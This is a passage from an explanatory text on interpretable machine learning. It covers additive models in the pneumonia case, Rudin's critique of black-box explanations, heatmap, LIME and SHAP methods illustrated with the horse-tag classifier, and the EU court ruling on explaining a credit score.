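*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the new model was as accurate as the best networks of the 1990s.

### Finding and removing the asthma term

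A doctor reviewing the graphs can see that the one for asthma slopes downwards, and can set it to zero or redraw it. The training program centres each graph so that its average contribution across patients is zero, which means that removing one doesn't change the average score.

The same graphs revealed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. The database had recorded both normal and missing values as zero.

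No such edit is possible in a network. The network in the 1997 study had 63 inputs, eight hidden units and about 600 weights. The effect of asthma varies from case to case, as a pixel's effect does in the digit network, so there is no single number to change from negative to positive. A programmer could set the asthma input to "no" for every patient, or retrain the network without that input. But another feature in the data counts how many of ten listed diseases, including asthma, a patient has. A retrained network could infer whether a patient has asthma from that count and the other nine diseases.

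An additive model retrained without asthma could do the same, which is a reason to edit the finished curve instead. The doctor still has to choose the new value. Zero is surely too low, since asthma patients are at higher risk without hospital care, and a better number can't be estimated from the data.

The method also catches an error only if a doctor notices that a graph looks wrong. Suppose aggressive treatment had halved the apparent risk from heart failure without reversing it. The curve would still slope upwards, as doctors expect, so they would probably leave it alone. Still, doctors can look for such errors in the graphs, which they couldn't do with only the network's accuracy figures. Caruana (2017) told an audience that even a model with an AUC of 0.95 is not safe to use on patients until an expert can understand and edit it.

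### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Instead of building a readable model, the team could have kept the network and added a tool to explain it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this is the wrong choice whenever a decision can seriously affect someone's life.

Part of Rudin's argument is that a tool's simplified imitation of a model must be wrong somewhere, because if it were perfect, nobody would need the original. An imitation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Even when the two agree, they may rely on different factors. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record may never use race, but because race correlates with both in the data, an imitation could match its predictions using race.

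Opaque models also cause practical problems. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance that a form has at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. A judge who knows something the score leaves out, such as how serious the present crime was, also can't tell how much to adjust the score.

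Much greater accuracy might justify these drawbacks, but Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the results led the team to correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that a limited amount of data usually allows many different models of about equal accuracy, and that a large set of such models probably contains a simple one.

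Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

The pneumonia case supports Rudin well, since an imitation of the network might have obscured or missed the asthma rule. COMPAS is weaker evidence because, as Rudin notes, it is secret but not especially complicated, so publishing it would solve much of the problem. The claim that explanations must be wrong is also too broad. It holds for imitations, but a counterfactual statement, such as that a patient would have been admitted with a breathing rate above 40, can be exactly true of an opaque model. Rudin fairly replies that such statements still don't help a doctor or judge take outside information into account, but this limits their usefulness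 without making them false.

### Images, text and correlated features

Additive models need features that are meaningful individually, as a patient's age is and a single pixel isn't. Rudin concedes that deep networks have major advantages in computer vision, but offers networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head. These were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. The comparisons determine the answer, so they explain it faithfully but incompletely. The network still computes the similarity between two patches in a way people can't follow, and it may match them on something other than the head. Text is even harder for additive models, because the meaning of a word can depend on all the others at once, and these models only include interactions between pairs of features.

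Correlated features can make a model's curves misleading even in tables of patient data. Like the weight for vaccination in Lipton's flu example, a feature's curve depends on which other features the model includes, so it may differ from how the feature relates to the disease. *Correcting Misinterpretations of Additive Models* (Clark, 2025) studies suppression, in which a feature helps only by cancelling noise in another. Suppose a thermometer reads too high in warm rooms. A model given both the reading and the room temperature will subtract from the predicted risk for warm rooms to correct the reading. A doctor who looks at the room-temperature curve could wrongly conclude that warm rooms protect patients.

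Including pairs of variables also makes the curves harder to read. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the surfaces such models learn are often so jagged that practitioners can't check them against what they know. Koike restricts each surface to a single smooth hill or valley. In predicting bicycle rentals, adding pairs to a standard additive model cut its error from 99.8 to 49.4. Koike's restricted model had an error of 66.0, so it kept about two-thirds of that improvement.

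### The cost in accuracy

Recent evidence on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a feature, is mixed. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, compared interpretable models, focusing on newer additive ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* calls their results strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) also finds that a network designed to keep its curves readable performs comparably to its opaque counterpart.

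*TabArena* (2025), a large public benchmark that rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess, is less favourable to the additive model with pairs. The explainable boosting machine, a modern version of that model, scored 1,292 after tuning, and a neural network called RealMLP scored 1,569. A gap of 400 points means expected odds of 10 to 1 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so this gap of 277 means the network should win about 83 per cent of the time.

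However, Elo counts wins and ignores their size. *TabArena* also reports that the best method on each dataset had, on average, an error 14.4 per cent lower than the boosting machine's and 6.4 per cent lower than RealMLP's. RealMLP's figure is above zero because no method is best on every dataset. If the error is 1 minus the AUC, the best method would have an AUC of about 0.914 where the boosting machine had 0.900.

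The gap has probably widened since 2025. The leaders are now foundation models, large networks trained in advance on many tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranked one first on the benchmark in September 2026, and by November *TabAbax* (2026) listed another, Kumo-Tabular, as first of 99 methods. Their Elo scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025, because Elo depends on which methods are included.

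How much accuracy an interpretable model loses also depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where many features interact at once, but stay competitive on tables, particularly small ones. There is also no single interpretable method to rely on. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested sixteen methods on 216 datasets and found boosting machines among the leaders at predicting quantities, but no stable ranking for yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient will die.

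*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) challenges Rudin more directly. It turns a black box's explanations into a predictor and measures how much accuracy is lost. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the data, and the loss from using its explanations was small. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations can keep its accuracy and still show most of what an interpretable model would have shown. But the paper's additive model used smooth curves called splines, which Caruana and colleagues found did worse than their own method on the pneumonia data, so the 0.017 gap may overstate how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up. Explanations that predict well on average can also still be wrong about a particular patient.

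Rudin is right that interpretable models need not be less accurate, but on current evidence they often are, by a modest amount, even on tabular data. Requiring organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable models fits this evidence better than assuming that one exists that is as accurate as an opaque model.

Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that following their network would cut admissions enough to save about 1.5 billion dollars a year in the United States. They compared the network with doctors' actual decisions, so the estimate doesn't show how much the network would save over the readable models, which did almost as well. The estimate also assumes that hospital patients the network would have sent home would have done as well there, an assumption that fails for asthma patients. Of the 394 test patients the network would have sent home, 132 had been treated in hospital.

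### How good the curves are as explanations

The curves are completely faithful to the model, because its score is their sum, but they don't describe the disease. "Asthma lowered your score by 0.4" is a correct account of the calculation, but a patient who takes it as medical information will be badly misled. Caruana and colleagues say that their models rest on correlation and that experts have to work out the causes.

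The curves are intelligible only if there are few enough to read. A doctor can read 56 graphs in an afternoon, but nobody will read all 4,456 terms in the model the same researchers built to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For that model, they sorted the terms by how much each contributed to an individual patient's risk. The top six for one patient were all drugs, several of them for cancer, which suggested that the patient was having aggressive chemotherapy.

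The curves can also be used to answer contrastive questions, such as why one patient scored higher than another. Subtracting one patient's list of contributions from the other's gives the exact difference, term by term. In principle, anyone can predict the model's output for a new patient by reading values off the curves and adding them up. It takes experiments to show whether people who can see inside a model are better at predicting its output or noticing its mistakes.

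The curves work well for a doctor who wants to challenge a decision, because the doctor can point to the asthma term and say that it should not count in favour of sending someone home. A patient could challenge a decision this way only if the hospital showed them the terms and someone explained why asthma patients had done so well.

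## An image classifier that recognised horses by a printed tag

Doctors could find the asthma rule because the pneumonia model had a separate curve for asthma. A model that classifies photographs has no such curves, because its inputs are pixels. Researchers often explain these models with heatmaps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the output. In a well-known case, heatmaps revealed that a classifier that scored well on horses often relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

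### The tag in the corner

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Classifiers have to identify which of 20 kinds of object, such as boats, sheep and horses, appear in each photograph. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two models on this collection in *Analyzing Classifiers*.

One was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. It calculates statistics about small patterns, such as the directions of edges, for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and gives each statistic a weight. The table shows both models' average precision, which is 100 per cent when a model ranks every photograph of the object above every photograph without it.

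| Object | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network | What the Fisher vector heatmaps highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool, and some of the grass |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water below the boat |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Bottom left corner |
| Average of all 20 | 60.0% | 72.1% | |

The two models did almost equally well on horses, so their scores alone would not have revealed that they worked differently. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a copyright tag.

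*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such tags, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. When the researchers removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the classifier detected a horse.

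A person recognises a horse by its body and would ignore the tag. Researchers name this kind of mistake after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the person's face. The tag is a similar shortcut, because it predicts the right answer in this collection but has nothing to do with horses.

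The tag can't account for the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse photographs didn't have one. Many of those came from riding competitions, and in them the classifier relied on the hurdles. The test photographs had the same tags and hurdles as the training photographs, so these shortcuts improved its accuracy on the test, much as the asthma rule improved accuracy on the hospital data. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the classifier to miss horses in photographs from other sources. It did misclassify an unusual boat, a shipwreck on dry land, as an aeroplane.

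The classifier's design made the tag easy to learn. It keeps separate statistics for each quarter of the picture, so it can give a separate weight to a pattern that always appears at the bottom left. The network, by contrast, had already learned from ImageNet what horses look like, so the tag was less useful to it.

### Passing the score back to the pixels

The heatmaps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the units of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share in the same way, and continues until it reaches the pixels. In symbols, the relevance of unit i is

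Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, which is its activation times the weight between them.

An invented network has two inputs, a tag and a horse, both with the value 1. Hidden unit A receives 3 from the tag and 1 from the horse, so its activation is 4. Hidden unit B receives 2 from the horse and nothing from the tag, so its activation is 2. The output is A plus half of B, or 4 + 1 = 5.

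On the way back, A gets 4 of the 5 points and B gets 1. Three-quarters of A's input came from the tag, so A passes 3 points to the tag and 1 to the horse. B passes its 1 point to the horse. The tag ends up with 3 points and the horse with 2, which again add up to 5.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel out. If a unit receives +10 and −9, their sum is 1, so the rule assigns the inputs 10 times and −9 times the unit's relevance. One remedy adds a constant to the denominator, and another handles positive and negative contributions separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the first for the Fisher vector classifier and the second for the network, so some of the difference between the two models' heatmaps might come from this difference in method. The edited photographs are better evidence because they don't depend on any rule for dividing up the score.

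Bach and colleagues also tested the heatmaps more broadly by replacing regions of a picture with random noise, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest, and recording how quickly the classifier's score fell. The score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order, so the highlighted regions did affect the classifier's score.

### Greying out parts of the picture

Relevance propagation needs access to the inside of the model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, only needs to run it. The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". For a photograph, it works like this:

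1. Divide the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the score from which patches are visible, and show the user the patches with the largest coefficients.

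Each copy has the weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight declines with distance. The linear model g minimises Σ π (f − g)², where f is the real model's score. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of patches in the explanation, to ten in their photograph example.

Suppose a horse photograph has only two patches, the tag and the horse, and LIME halves the weight of an altered copy for each patch it greys out. All the numbers are invented.

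| Copy | Real model's score for "horse" | Weight | Linear model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Horse greyed out | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Tag greyed out | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Both greyed out | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The best linear model is 0.12 + 0.66 × tag + 0.14 × horse, where each patch counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it isn't. LIME would therefore highlight the tag. The linear model is off by 0.02 for the original but by 0.08 for the copy with both patches missing, because that copy has the lowest weight.

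LIME's single figure of 0.14 for the horse doesn't show that the horse's effect depends on the tag. Greying out the horse lowers the real score by 0.08 when the tag is visible and by 0.26 when it isn't. LIME's figures also depend on how it weights the four copies. If all four counted equally, the tag would get 0.69 and the horse 0.17. SHAP, a related tool, uses weights from game theory instead. A real photograph has too many patches to try every combination, so LIME takes a random sample, and a second run can give a different answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

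Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. If the real model is very non-linear even close to the original picture, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Selecting patches also can't express some rules, such as labelling every sepia photograph "retro".

### Huskies, wolves and a religious newsgroup

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, to test whether explanations help people notice shortcuts. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, and none of the huskies did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

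They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
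|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but everyone saw the explanations second, so some students may have noticed the snow just from looking at the pictures again. Snow is also easy to recognise, and these students already knew that models learn shortcuts.

A second experiment is more convincing because its question had a right answer and its participants weren't experts. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones was 94.0 per cent accurate on test messages. One of its features was the word "Posting", part of the message header. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, nearly always atheist ones. On religious and atheist websites, the classifier was only 57.3 per cent accurate. Another version, trained after the researchers had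 removed many such words, was 88.6 per cent accurate on the messages and 69.0 per cent on the websites. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people recruited online which of the two would work better in the real world. With explanations to compare, most chose the second, although the first had scored higher on the usual accuracy test.

### Texture and shape

The horse tag was an accident of one collection, and choosing the photographs more carefully would have avoided it. But even networks trained on good photographs can recognise objects differently from people. In 2018 many researchers assumed that these networks combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

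They showed such pictures to people for 300 milliseconds each and asked them to click on one of 16 icons, then gave the same pictures to four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, chose it 22.1 per cent of the time, and the network that came closest to people chose it 42.9 per cent of the time.

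The training photographs help to explain this. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an animal's outline, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures, so networks had little need to learn whole shapes. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, its answer matched the shape 81 per cent of the time.

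Later work casts doubt on the measurement. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the elephant skin covered the background as well as the cat, so networks received much more texture than shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have prompted them to think of shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing texture from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as retraining them on repainted pictures did.

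Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. With the texture smoothed away, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy, so it didn't depend heavily on texture. But after they cut each picture into 36 squares and shuffled them, which destroys the shapes of parts such as heads and wheels, it kept only 28 per cent, whereas people kept 76 per cent. The pictures were mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified very confidently, and only twenty people took part. Even so, the experiment suggests that the older networks differed from people in their dependence on local shape, not texture.

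Newer training methods have narrowed the difference. The same ResNet-50 design kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures after modern training, and models trained on both pictures and text came closest to people overall. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained a network on images that imitate how eyesight develops in childhood. One version scored 0.83 for shape, compared with 0.88 for children aged four to six, but its accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reported that standard image networks still mostly follow texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shift towards shape. It relied on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, so some of Burgert and colleagues' objections may also apply to it.

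A model can favour shape without seeing shapes as people do. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested leading models that handle both pictures and text. The models recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect at both. Newer models have since replaced them, so the gap may now be smaller.

### Patterns that people cannot see

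Adversarial examples are pictures, like those Lipton mentioned, that fool a classifier after changes too slight for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes alter patterns that help predict the right answer. Many researchers had taken the examples for meaningless errors.

They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number. Let the label y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and scale f so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that f tends to be high for the first class and low for the second. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ allowed to each picture:

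E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. A faint pattern of pixels that predicts "cat" as well as a cat's ears do is just as natural a feature for the network to use.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly, so that an existing network mistook it for another class, and then gave it that wrong label. A picture that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

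The new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time when the wrong labels were random, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network with normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs might be labelled cats. Anything visible in the pictures would then teach the network the wrong answer, but it was still right 43.7 per cent of the time, so it must have learned from the small alterations.

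Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples do not depend on useful patterns. Their test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the patterns belong to cats in general or result from how somebody gathered these photographs. People can sometimes detect the patterns too. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did better than chance for most of the images.

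Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They think the problem has to be fixed during training, for example by making the network withstand small changes. Their result supports the weaker version of Fazi's claim, that networks use features we have no words for. It also creates a problem for heatmaps, because an invisible pattern spread over a cat's body would produce a heatmap that covers the cat.

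### Testing heatmaps against known answers

If a heatmap shows what a model has learned, it should change when the model's learned weights are erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and comparing the heatmaps before and after.

The simplest method they tested shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Its heatmaps changed considerably, as they should. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient but discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its heatmaps hardly changed, and showed much the same bird whether or not the network had learned anything about birds. A program that traces edges without using any model produced similar pictures.

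Other methods had mixed results. One multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. After randomisation, its heatmaps no longer showed which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but the outline of the bird was still visible, so a person might not have noticed anything wrong. This result matters for relevance propagation because its basic rule is equivalent to that method in simple networks that replace negative sums with zero. In the invented network with the tag and the horse, the tag's gradient is 3 and its value is 1, and multiplying them gives the tag the same 3 points.

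In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit in the images.

Two papers questioned how much these tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results depend on the pictures used. When it tested pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their heatmaps differed from those of a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how the weights are randomised, and that all methods that leave gradients unmodified respond to the randomisation.

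These replies show that a method that fails the test on one kind of picture isn't necessarily useless, but not that guided backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs, where the most prominent edges usually belong to the object people expect to see highlighted. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to its own heatmaps.

Passing the test means only that a heatmap depends on the model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data to test whether heatmaps could expose them. In one case, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children below the age of puberty and trained a network to estimate age from the images. They then measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlighted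 only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and unrelated pictures score close to 0.

| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies (SmoothGrad) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Gradients summed from a baseline to the full picture (integrated gradients) | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

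The heatmaps highlighted the tag, but they also did so in a network that didn't use it. With dog breeds, the gradient matched the tag better in the network that didn't use it (0.76) than in the one that did (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut but doesn't prove there is one. The heatmaps were much worse at revealing a third kind of shortcut, a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

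In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among those who had no warning about shortcuts and saw no explanations, the median rating was 4 for both the sound classifier and the one that used a shortcut. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median was still 4 for the sound classifier but fell to 3 for the one that used a shortcut, so people were more doubtful of it but did not reject it. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, knew that there might be a shortcut and used a tool that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance.

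In the horse case, the researchers found the tag without being warned about it, but they had many heatmaps, including ones for photographs that contained the tag. Someone who looks only at pictures without the tag can't see it highlighted. Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to search a whole collection of pictures. A program makes a heatmap for every picture, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones. A person then looks at a few examples from each group. For horses, the program found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in upright pictures and tags in wide ones.

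The same search found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed the more reliable of the two models. The network needs square inputs, so the researchers had padded non-square pictures by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had examined heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* provides tools for such searches and repeats the analysis of the horse photographs.

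This is a good reply to the claim that heatmaps can't reveal unknown shortcuts. It works best for shortcuts that appear in the same place in many pictures, such as a tag or a border. It would probably miss faint patterns spread over the whole image. A person also still has to decide whether a group of heatmaps looks suspicious.

### Where, but not what or why

If the method is sound and someone confirms the result by changing the highlighted region, a heatmap can show which part of a picture the model relied on, but not what it used there. The horse classifier was an easy case because the highlighted corner contained little except the tag, which anyone could recognise. With a picture of a cat in elephant skin, a heatmap that covers the animal's side could mean that the network used its outline, its texture or a pattern nobody can see, because all three occupy the same pixels.

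Ribeiro and colleagues may have read too much into one of their own examples. A network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They took this as a sign that the network was behaving reasonably, since both kinds of guitar have one. But the network may have responded to parallel lines or the colour of the wood, and LIME would have highlighted the same area.

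Finding out what the model used requires changing one property and leaving the others alone, as Burgert and colleagues did with texture and shape. Finding out why a feature works requires knowledge from outside the model, such as how people assembled the collection of photographs. The tag presumably predicted horses because one source had supplied many of the horse photographs.

The heatmaps were good enough for the researchers who examined the horse classifier, because they could recognise the tag and edit the photographs to check whether the classifier relied on it. A patient who sees a coloured patch on an X-ray can't do any of this. Even if the patch is exactly where a doctor would look, the patient won't know whether the model found a fracture there or something else.

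## A phone contract refused in Austria because of a credit score

A woman in Austria, known in court records as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost 10 euros a month. The phone company refused because an automated credit assessment by a scoring company, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her too great a risk. CK wanted to know how the scoring company had reached this result, and their dispute eventually came before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the decision.

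### What the company disclosed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the scoring company to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough. It had sent her a score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her.

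In October 2019 an Austrian federal court held that this did not enable CK to understand how the company had predicted her behaviour. The company disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, but the city decided that the company had already met its obligation. She sued again, and an administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose.

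The Vienna court also noticed that the information CK received seemed to contradict the facts. It showed that her credit standing was very good, but according to the actual assessment she could not pay 10 euros a month. The company had apparently explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

An employee in a phone shop would probably have asked whether CK had paid her earlier bills. The expert's examples of data that might have gone into the score were CK's date of birth, address and sex, which she shares with many people who pay their bills and many who don't. CK also can't tell from "equal weighting" whether her address counted for or against her.

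The judges did not describe the model, which may have been a simple formula. Much of the opacity CK faced came from secrecy, which disclosure can remove. But someone still had to decide what a useful disclosure would contain.

### Why a formula is not enough

The expert thought that CK needed at least four things:

1. the personal data that the company had used as factors
2. the mathematical formula behind the score
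3. the value it had assigned to her for each factor
4. the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages

The expert wanted the company to add a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after the customer's, so that she could check the other information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because she could not be expected to understand them. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. The explanation is meant to let her express her point of view and contest the decision, as the GDPR entitles her to do.

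The judges suggested that the Vienna court could find the standard met if the company told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The judges offered it as an option for this kind of profiling and did not hold that it is always enough. They also required the company to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had disclosed to her.

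Trade secrets can limit what CK sees, but a company's claim to one is not enough. The company must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much to show CK. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges held that EU law does not allow such a general rule.

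### The same refusal explained with SHAP

An invented scoring model with three inputs shows how much depends on the choice of explanation. Everyone starts with 40 points and gains one point for every 100 euros of monthly income. Each missed payment on record subtracts 5 points, or 10 points for anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. Applicants need 40 points to get a contract.

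One applicant earns 1,800 euros a month, has three missed payments and moved a year ago. Her score is 40 + 18 − 30 = 28, so the company refuses her.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most widely used tools for explaining such a decision. It applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's joint gains among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the members and divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among them. Suppose the reference is a typical customer who earns 2,400 euros, has no missed payments and has lived at the same address for eight years. This customer scores 64, so the difference to divide is −36.

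It begins by giving the model mixtures of the two people:

| Inputs taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 64 |
| Income | 58 |
| Missed payments | 49 |
| Time at address | 64 |
| Income and missed payments | 43 |
| Income and time at address | 58 |
| Missed payments and time at address | 34 |
| All three | 28 |

The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

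where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S come from the applicant and the rest from the reference customer. The formula amounts to switching the inputs over one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each input makes. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other inputs, and 1/6 when it contains one.

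| Input | Switched first (weight 1/3) | After one other input (weight 1/6 each) | Switched last (weight 1/3) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −15 | −15 after income, −30 after address | −30 | −22.5 |
| Time at address | 0 | 0 after income, −15 after payments | −15 | −7.5 |
| Income | −6 | −6 after payments, −6 after address | −6 | −6 |

The contributions add up to −36, as they should. According to SHAP, the missed payments were the main reason for the refusal and had three times the effect of her recent move.

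This answer depends on the reference customer. Suppose the company instead compares her with someone who only just passed, scoring 41, and who has an income of 1,600 euros, three missed payments and three years at the same address. The missed payments now contribute 0, because both people have three, while time at address contributes −15 and income +2. In practice SHAP usually averages over many reference customers, but somebody still has to choose them.

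### The smallest change that reverses the decision

To find a counterfactual explanation for her, a program searches for the altered applicant c that minimises

d(c, x) = |change in income| / 600 + |change in missed payments| / 1 + |change in years at address| / 5

subject to f(c) ≥ 40, where x is the real applicant and f is the model. Each change is divided by an invented figure for how much people typically differ on that input, so that euros and years can be compared.

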